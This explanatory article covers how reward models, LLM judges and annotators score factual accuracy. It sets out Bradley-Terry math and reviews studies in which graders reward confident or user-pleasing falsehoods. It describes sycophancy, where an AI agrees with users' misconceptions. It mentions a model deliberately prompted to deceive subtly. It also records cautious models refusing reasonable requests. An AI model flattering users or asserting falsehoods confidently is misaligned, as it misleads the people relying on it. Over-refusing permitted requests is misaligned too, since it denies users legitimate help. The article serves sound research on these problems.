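# How reward models and other graders score factual accuracy

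## What a preference pair teaches a reward model

A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to score text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Reward models are one kind of grader, a term for anything that scores or ranks answers. Other graders include human annotators, general language models instructed to act as judges, and small programs that check answers mechanically. AI developers use graders to decide which responses a language model should produce more often and to compare finished models. Factual accuracy is only one of the qualities that affect a grader's score. Training moves a model toward whatever scores well, so it matters whether the score depends on accuracy or on something that merely tends to accompany it.

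Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two responses form a preference pair, with the annotator's pick labeled "chosen" and the other labeled "rejected".

### Five answers to one question

The question "Why is the sky blue?" has a settled answer, which makes it a convenient test case. Here are five responses to it:

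- (A) "Air molecules scatter short wavelengths of sunlight more strongly than long ones, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." This is correct.
- (B) "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean." This is confident and false.
- (C) "The sky's colour follows from well-understood properties of light and air." This is a confident non-answer: the tone is assured, and the explanation is missing.
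- (D) "I think it's because air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly." This is answer A with a hedge, a wording that marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it.
- (E) "I don't know." This is an abstention.

A grader that scored answers by factual accuracy would put A and D above the other three and B last, because a reader who believes the ocean story is worse off than one who got no answer. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document on how its assistants should behave, gives a similar ranking, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. That puts the sky answers in the order A, D, E, B.

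C doesn't fit anywhere in the ranking, and reasonable people differ on whether it should beat E. Everything in C is true, and it at least directs the reader to light and air rather than the sea. But a reader may mistake it for an explanation, whereas a reader told "I don't know" will look elsewhere. The choice depends on whether one grades the sentences themselves or their effect on the reader.

The ranking of D against A is also disputed, though less sharply. The two contain the same physics, so a grader that scores only content would rate them equally. OpenAI counts a needless hedge as a small fault. In one of its examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a string of characters which a standard procedure computes from the text. An assistant that gives the right string after "If I remember correctly" has a "minor issue", whereas one that gives the string from memory and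 also recommends a proper tool complies fully. But if the writer of D was unsure, the hedge was honest, and a grader that sees only the text cannot know whether it was. A grader that ranks B above A, D or E has made a mistake, but one that ranks C above E has taken a position on a disputed question.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives it in two steps. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength, p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any number, the chance becomes

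```
P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r_i - r_j))
```

The score r is the reward, and the reward margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. Suppose a reward model gives the scattering answer (A) 2.1 and the ocean answer (B) 0.6. The margin is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that an annotator prefers A. A margin of 0 would give 50%, a margin of 3 would give 95%, and a negative margin would make B the more likely choice.

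To build such a model, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then adjust the whole network to make this loss small across the training pairs:

```
loss = -ln P(chosen beats rejected)
```

With the margin at 1.5, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had instead chosen the ocean answer, the margin would be -1.5 and the loss 1.70. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The strength of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gives to the choice the annotator didn't make, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting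 a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences.

Only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful. Rewards of 2.1 and 0.6 imply the same 82% as rewards of 102.1 and 100.6, and Zhao shows that one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any predicted preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the fitted reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant. A reward of 3 on the sky question and a reward of 1 on a question about tax law therefore do not show that the sky answer is better. The scale also has no point above which an answer counts as true. If the only candidates are the ocean answer and the confident non-answer, one of them still gets the higher reward.

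The label also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Lambert reports that even when annotators give graded ratings, developers usually reduce them to chosen and rejected. Meta used the ratings in training its open model Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss based on the strength of the preference. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale.

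*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and the pairs are independent and unaffected by who labelled them. Real data often violate these assumptions, as in the dispute over C and E. If half the annotators always prefer the confident non-answer and the other half always prefer "I don't know", the labels split evenly and the best-fitting rewards for C and E are equal, even though no annotator considers the two answers equally good.

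### What developers do with the rewards

A developer can use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses per misconception. They then kept the response scored highest by the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response still agreed with the user's error about 75% of the time. An idealised grader that always prefers the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, but not to zero, because some sets of responses contained no truthful one.

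The other main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a response, receives a reward at the end, and changes its weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is typically the policy as it stood before this stage. Zhao proves that the ideal policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. The odds between two responses thus change by a factor of e^(margin/β). For the invented margin of 1.5, that factor is 20 when β is 0.5 and more than three million when β is 0.1. Practical training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. An 82% preference among annotators can therefore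 become near-certainty in the policy. Best-of-N is more extreme, since it always keeps the top-scoring response, however small its lead.

### Reward models, LLM judges and checking programs

As described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a reward model computes its score in one pass through the network. It writes no explanation. It learns its scoring standard from the training pairs. Nobody can read that standard directly from the model's weights, and changing it takes new data and new training.

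An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score an answer or pick the best of several. The prompt contains part of the standard the judge applies. Lambert reprints a well-known example from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard the length and order of the answers, write a short explanation, and then name a winner or declare a tie. Accuracy is one of six qualities, and the prompt has no instruction about what to do when a detailed answer is false. A developer can quickly add one, but the judge may still not know enough about the subject, such as physics, to recognize a false answer.

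A program that checks responses doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs reward models and LLM judges on the same prompts, uses such programs for part of its test. For an instruction like "Answer without the letter u", a few lines of code can check whether a response complies. Developers also use such checks as a training signal, mostly in mathematics and programming, and call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method needs a property that code can check, and explanations seldom have one. A program that searched answers to the sky question for the word "scatter" would pass answer A, but it would also pass the false answer "Air does not scatter light; the sky reflects the ocean."

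That leaves most explanations to reward models and LLM judges, and reward models get their standard from pairs.

### Why did the chosen answer win?

A preference pair records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. In Zhao's medical example, the chosen answer is cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. We can't tell from this one label how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a starker example, in which every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one. The annotator always picks the large red box, so size and colour explain the data equally well.

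Correctness and confidence can become hard to separate in the same way. In an example with invented figures, annotators repeatedly compare a correct answer with a false one. The two always differ by one unit of confidence, about the distance between "I think it is" and "it is". When the correct answer is the more confident one, annotators pick it 90% of the time.

Suppose the data contain only pairs of this sort. A reward model with one weight for correctness and one for confidence must produce a margin of ln 9, or 2.20, for the formula to yield 90%. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so any two weights that add up to 2.20 fit the training data perfectly. If the correctness weight is 2.20 and the confidence weight is zero, a false answer that is one unit more confident than the correct one loses nine times out of ten. If the weights are swapped, the false answer wins nine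 times out of ten.

Now add pairs in which the correct answer is the less confident one, and let annotators pick it 60% of the time. There are two equations, and the weights follow:

```
correctness + confidence = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9   = 2.20
correctness - confidence = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

correctness = (ln 9 + ln 1.5) / 2 = 1.30
confidence  = (ln 9 - ln 1.5) / 2 = 0.90
```

Correctness has the larger weight, but of two equally correct answers, the one that is a unit more confident wins 71% of the time. A false answer that is two units more confident than the correct one scores about 0.49 higher (2 × 0.90 - 1.30) and wins 62% of the time. The two are equally likely to win when the confidence gap is about 1.45 units.

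The table below shows the sky answers' scores under these weights, with a correct explanation coded as 1 and anything else as 0. It also includes an emphatic version of the ocean answer ("It is an established scientific fact that the sky reflects the ocean").

| Answer | Correct | Confidence | Invented reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and plain | 1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| B, false and emphatic | 0 | 2 | 1.79 |
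| D, correct and hedged | 1 | 0 | 1.30 |
| B, false and plain | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C, confident non-answer | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| E, "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The plain ocean answer and the confident non-answer get the same score because a model with only these two features cannot distinguish a falsehood from an empty sentence. Both beat "I don't know" 71% of the time, which reverses OpenAI's order in B's case. Under RLHF with β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the plain ocean answer relative to "I don't know" by 7,776.

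An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. In both kinds of training pair, the invented model gives the correct answer the higher reward, so it would also rank fresh pairs of the same kinds correctly every time. It fails only when the confidence gap is wider than any in the data, and a policy trained to maximize reward is likely to produce such gaps. The failure also depends on confidence adding reward at a constant rate, which may not hold in a real network. The Ties section of RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, would catch the problem earlier. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one and that the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. In the invented model, the scores of the two correct answers, A and D, differ by 0.90, while D outscores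 the plain ocean answer by only 0.41.

Researchers have fitted weights of this kind to real preferences. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) builds a reward model this way: a prompted language model scores each response on separate features, and logistic regression on the differences yields a weight for each feature. Sharma and colleagues used the approach to study human choices. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 mark which response had more of each of 23 readable features, and fitted the weights. The result predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs both raised a response's chance of winning. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, far less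 than the 21 points for confidence in the invented example. But under the same formula, four features worth 6 points each, all favoring the same response, would together raise its chance of winning from 50% to 72%.

A reward model fitted correctly to the example puts a positive weight on confidence, because confidence predicts the annotators' choices. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same situation in Skywork, a public preference dataset, where a reward model learns to exploit surface cues because they do predict the chosen response. Such weights are far from the ideal that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sets out for knowledge questions, in which the weight on factual accuracy should far exceed the weight on politeness, and irrelevant qualities should have weights near zero. When an annotator cannot check an answer, a confident tone may be a fair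 clue to the accuracy of human writers, since people who know the answer tend to sound sure. But a policy under training can adopt the tone without acquiring the knowledge, and its tone then no longer helps the annotator judge whether the answer is correct.

Asking people what they value also doesn't establish how much each quality affects their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much various qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100 in importance, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. But among responses to the same prompt, features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to represent the stated priorities.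 The participants may still have cared about facts, since a measure computed from wording is a poor proxy for truth, and people who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. However, they rewarded accuracy as they perceived it, so the label in a preference pair records at most perceived accuracy.

Data collection offers two ways to narrow the gap. One is to attach a stated reason to each comparison, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* does. The resulting reward models confused cause and coincidence significantly less often than earlier methods did, though the experiments used an agent's sequences of actions, not written answers. The other way is to collect more pairs in which the correct answer is the hesitant one. In the invented example, only those pairs separated the two weights, though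 annotators still chose the false answer 40% of the time.

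## What human annotators reward when they cannot check the facts

An annotator who knows that air scatters blue light will reject the answer that the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean, whatever the answer's tone. An annotator who doesn't know this must either look it up or judge the answer by its writing. In experiments from 2023, assertive answers misled people about the facts, and so did persuasive arguments for something the user already believed.

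### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone directly. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In four of the five conditions they added a preamble, an instruction about style that the annotators never saw. One preamble asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. The other two varied complexity, with one asking for short words suited to a child and the other for long words and technical terms.

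This produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded. The last group's ratings confirmed that the preambles had the intended effect. Since a preamble might also change how many errors an answer contains, the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which crowdworkers and authors found a factual error, excluding refusals.

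| Preamble | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers at a rate 22 percentage points below the authors' rate. For cautious answers, the gap was 5 points. The crowdworkers marked cautious answers as false three times as often as assertive ones, whereas the authors found errors in cautious answers only half as often. The authors noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex wording barely changed how many errors the crowdworkers marked.

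The researchers told these crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence to examine two answers for seven kinds of error. At the median rate of over £13 an hour, that comes to less than three minutes per pair. Pooling the verdicts probably widened the gap as well. Several crowdworkers judged each answer and the most common verdict counted, so one who looked up a claim and found it false could be outvoted by three who hadn't looked it up.

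The size of the gap is uncertain. Each of the five conditions had only about 60 of the 300 answers, and 24.6% matches 14 out of 57, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 37%. Even the low end is far above 2.2%, but the sample is too small to establish that assertive answers were less accurate than cautious ones. The researchers also rated the answers themselves, knowing the hypothesis, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The percentages describe 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones.

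Besides changing the tone, the cautious preamble raised the rate of refusal errors, meaning refusals of reasonable requests, from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The researchers wanted hedged explanations like answer D in the sky example, but often got something closer to E. They therefore left refusals out of the main comparison, though including them did not significantly change the conclusions. Cautious answers also received the lowest quality ratings, but their tone may be only part of the reason, since they were also shorter.

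In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 answers while another marked ten kinds of error in them. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. The raters may still have cared about facts, since refusals are easy to see and raters can't penalise factual errors they miss. In either case, a reward model trained on their scores would learn to score refusals below wrong answers, so "I don't know" would rank below the ocean answer, as in the invented example of the first section.

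Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its quality rating, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't establish that an assertive tone raises ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. At equal quality ratings, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The two model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that RLHF caused the difference.

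### When the false answer agrees with the user

If a user writes, "I think the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean," and asks for a comment, the correct answer, that air scatters blue light more than red, contradicts them, while an answer that repeats the ocean explanation agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

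In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three kinds of reply to each. The first was a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," and the second added an explanation. The third was a convincing paragraph in favour of the misconception, written by a language model instructed to deceive subtly and selected by best-of-N sampling with a reward model. They did not optimise the explained correction in this way, so the test deliberately favours the falsehood.

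They also sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes "Climate change is a hoax", and the hardest includes the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeable falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but at the hardest level the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Both corrections are true, so the difference between them came from the explanation. A developer who wants a reward model to favour the truth in such cases should therefore train the policy to explain its corrections, because a bare correction will probably score below the falsehood.

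The human test compared the falsehood only with the explained correction. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons, and the researchers told them not to consult outside sources. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no particular reason to want the reply to agree with the user who had, so their mistakes probably reflect persuasive writing more than a preference for flattery.

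Separate evidence suggests that annotators reward agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues repeated the feature analysis from the first section, using different parts of Anthropic's preference data or leaving out individual features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of the annotators' choices, and in some runs authoritativeness was even stronger. That fits the assertiveness results, though here GPT-4 judged which response was more authoritative.

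The misconception test also has weaknesses. The hardest level contains only about 33 items, so the 45% represents roughly 15 of them. Informed people disagree about some items, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and the researchers warn that a few statements on their list may be true. The difficulty scale is uneven because Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so most levels differ only slightly in estimated probability. A model's estimates are also an imperfect measure of what people find hard.

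In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the research does not evaluate human perception, although sycophancy happens between a model and a person. The crowdworkers in the misconception test recorded which reply was better, but we can't tell from this whether they noticed that one reply was telling the user what the user wanted to hear, or whether noticing would have changed their choice.

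### Newer reward models still favour agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the correct option the highest reward. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the model favoured that answer instead.

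The rates ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the leaderboard, favoured the user's wrong answer 30.8% of the time overall, 51.0% on school mathematics and 11.7% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options. The higher rate on mathematics may seem surprising, since a sum has a definite answer.

Some of these switches are defensible. A user's suggestion is evidence, though often weak, and a reward model can rank the right option first by luck. With four options, random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the questions, and all of those would stay in the test. Luck may explain some of the switches by DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, which did no better than chance when Fein and colleagues had it tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones. Luck is a less plausible explanation for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which picked the correct solution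 81% of the time in that comparison but favoured the user's wrong answer on 75.6% of the mathematics questions it had got right.

As a simple correction, the researchers then found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing replies from disagreeing ones, and removed it before computing the reward. The same method had worked on the models' bias against hedged answers. The next table gives the results on mathematics. Its last column covers questions that the reward model got wrong on its own and for which the user suggested the right answer.

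| Reward model | Favours user's wrong answer, before → after | Favours user's right answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% → 78.5% | 61.1% → 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 35.3% → 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |

The correction reduced harmful agreement in four of the five models, mostly by a little, and reduced useful agreement in all five, mostly by a lot. In the fifth model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, harmful agreement rose. On some of the other datasets the correction reduced harmful agreement more, but usually with a similar loss of useful agreement. On the reasoning tasks, for instance, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0% and its useful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that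 these models' representations of agreement with the user overlap with signals of quality. That seems plausible, because users are often right, and a good reply usually addresses what the user said.

Although this method failed, Sharma and colleagues had some success in 2023 with a much cruder one. They began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for an assessment of factual accuracy regardless of the user's beliefs. With this added, the same Claude 2 reward model selected truthful responses more often, though still much less often than an ideal grader would have. The model could evidently distinguish some truths from falsehoods that it had been scoring higher.

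It is harder to say how much of the sycophancy in finished assistants comes from their graders. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, from the initial text-prediction stage to release. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the initial models but present in every version after further training. That training included imitating example answers as well as preference training, so the result can't be attributed to reward models alone. In Anthropic's experiments, some sycophancy was also already present when reinforcement learning began, and the reward model failed to remove it.

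Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If agreement simply added a fixed bonus to a response's score, it should mainly overturn the loosely held answers. However, these models were assistants, and reward models may fail differently.

### Asking for a separate correctness rating

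If a single preference label mixes accuracy with tone and agreement, one remedy is to ask annotators about accuracy separately, as Nvidia researchers have done in a series of public datasets. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of about 37,000 responses for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains the same kinds of ratings for 21,362 responses, mostly from stronger models, with at least three annotators for each response.

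Helpfulness had a correlation with correctness of 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second. Its correlation with verbosity was only 0.26 and 0.06, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, factual accuracy largely determines how helpful they are. If so, these annotators rewarded facts far more consistently than the crowdworkers in the assertiveness study did.

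The annotators may also have formed one impression of a response and recorded it as two ratings. Hosking and colleagues had found signs of this when they included, as an attention check, answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these answers as worse, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. In HelpSteer2, the correctness and helpfulness ratings matched more closely than two annotators' correctness ratings did. Agreement between annotators on correctness was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the correctness rating reflects a good deal of general approval.

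The HelpSteer2 guidelines add to the overlap by including completeness in the definition of correctness, so a response loses points for missing information as well as for false information. Under these rules, the confident non-answer about "properties of light and air" would lose points although nothing in it is false. The ocean answer would get 0 out of 4. "I don't know" could also get 0, since the lowest grade covers responses that don't attempt the task. However, under a separate instruction, annotators should rate a response that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts.

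Separate ratings let developers decide how much correctness should count. The reward models that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2 output five scores, one for each quality, and the researchers combined them with weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they gave correctness a weight of 0.8, helpfulness 0.65 and verbosity -0.4, after searching for the weights that scored highest on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. But the helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so putting more weight on one changes few rankings. The cases that matter most for factual accuracy are the few in which the two ratings diverge, such as when an annotator finds an error in an answer that looks helpful.

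### More careful and better qualified annotators

The HelpSteer2 team also improved its annotation process. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.72 after the team clarified the guidelines, added human reviews and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.79 after the team dropped responses on which annotators still disagreed widely. The process discarded about half of the annotations. The remaining labels are more consistent, which helps in training a reward model, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. If three annotators all believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they agree perfectly, and a filter that removes dissenters may remove an annotator who checked the claim and rated it correctly.

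A small feature of the guidelines addresses that problem more directly by letting annotators mark their correctness rating as "not confident" when they couldn't verify key information. A developer could then send those responses to a specialist or leave them out of training, so that the reward model doesn't learn from guesses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the next dataset in the series, relies more on specialists. Annotators of science and mathematics questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five judging each sample. A physics graduate should have no trouble with the ocean answer and will need to look up fewer claims in general. But even specialists can overlook a false statement in a fluent answer, and measuring how often they do would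 require an independent fact-check of a sample of the rated responses, preferably by people who don't know which answers the annotators chose.

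## One wrong word in a polished answer: the RM-Bench test

In the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a cat sealed in a box with a radioactive atom counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B three one-sentence explanations of the thought experiment. The first correctly named the principle as quantum superposition and received a reward of 4.48. The second replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", a different quantum effect, and received 4.47. The third repeated this error, added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and received 4.66.

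Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin of 0.01 gives the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of beating the shorter false sentence. The longer false sentence leads the correct one by 0.18 and would win 54.5% of the time. Both preferences are weak, but the empty clause added 0.19 to the reward, while the right word added only about 0.01. Best-of-N would always pick the longer false sentence over the correct one. Under RLHF with β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the longer false sentence relative to the correct one by 6, but would multiply the odds of the correct sentence relative to the shorter false one by only 1.1.

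The example is less clear-cut than the ocean answer, since physicists would also describe the cat as entangled with the atom. The false sentence is still wrong, because it defines entanglement as being alive and dead at once. A reward model can only detect the error if it has learned some physics, so the example fairly represents the errors that a fluent answer can hide.

### Building the chat items

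RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and the chat portion tests factual answers. Liu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests to chatbots. They removed 286 prompts that didn't concern facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?", which left 519. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, and the researchers made a second version with factual errors inserted. Human annotators then checked that the first version was accurate and the second contained an error, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed.

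Most prompts were dropped. The paper's table of dataset statistics lists 129 chat items, while its text gives 183. The published scores fit 183. For example, a chat accuracy of 33.88% matches 186 correct out of 549 comparisons, which is three for each of 183 items. With 129 items there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number out of 387 gives 33.88%.

In RM-Bench, both answers to a prompt are based on text from the same model. In the original RewardBench, the better answer usually came from a stronger model than the worse one, so a reward model could score well by recognising the stronger model's writing.

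GPT-4o's answers were long and used Markdown, which produces headings, bold type and bullet points. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain-text answer, then summarise that to get a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens (word fragments) with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. The paper describes the annotators' check as coming before this rewriting, so a few summaries may have lost the inserted error.

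Each prompt now has three correct and three false answers, which makes nine comparisons:

| | False, concise | False, detailed | False, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies are each the average of the three cells with that label. In the Hard cells, the false answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. A grader that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, and one that always picked the plainer answer would do the reverse. Both would average 50% across Easy and Hard, the same as random guessing. A grader succeeds on a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher by any margin, even 4.48 to 4.47.

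Two of the three Hard cells compare a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a false one at least ten times as long. The longer answer also contains more information, and some readers might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a single correct sentence. RM-Bench counts that preference as a mistake. This is the right rule for a test of factual accuracy, but a reward model can fail a Hard comparison even if it detected the error. Style isn't perfectly matched in the Normal cells either. The detailed false answers average 406 tokens, 16% more than the correct ones, so a preference for length can lower accuracy somewhat there too. The test varies style only in length and formatting, not in hedging or vagueness.

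### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The paper's abstract highlights the Hard score because it is below chance, but that score averages four very different domains. The model's Hard accuracy was about 93% on safety, where the right choice is often a refusal of a harmful request, but 34% on chat, 28% on mathematics and 31% on code. The chat comparisons test factual accuracy, so the leading reward model of 2024 chose the false answer about two times out of three when that answer was more elaborate.

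The same model picked the correct chat answer 80% of the time when the styles matched, so it could usually detect the error. Converting the accuracies to log-odds, as in the invented example in the first section, gives a rough estimate of how much style mattered. The 80% becomes 1.38. A style advantage for the correct answer raised this to 2.89 on Easy, and a style disadvantage lowered it to -0.67 on Hard. Style therefore shifted the result by 1.5 in one direction and 2.1 in the other, both more than the 1.38 that correctness contributed on its own.

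Other models had quite different profiles on chat:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |
| SteerLM-70B | 41.4% | 60.5% | 68.9% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% |

SteerLM-70B scores 35 points higher than the Skywork model on Hard accuracy, largely because it favors shorter answers. But it is much worse than the Skywork model at finding the error when styles match, and it scores a short false answer above a longer correct one more often than not. SOLAR, a chat assistant that the researchers ran as a reward model, also favors shorter answers, but it has the highest Normal score in the table. Its chat results were the best of any model tested, but it did little better than chance on mathematics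 and code.

The last model in the table learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Its accuracy is close to chance when the two answers have the same style, and in almost all other cases it chooses by style. It apparently learned much more from the votes about length and formatting than about accuracy, as one would expect if voters seldom checked facts.

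Nvidia's Nemotron gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity, the approach described in the previous section. If the separation worked, a false answer would get a low correctness score regardless of its length. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so having a separate correctness score didn't enable the model to detect errors reliably.

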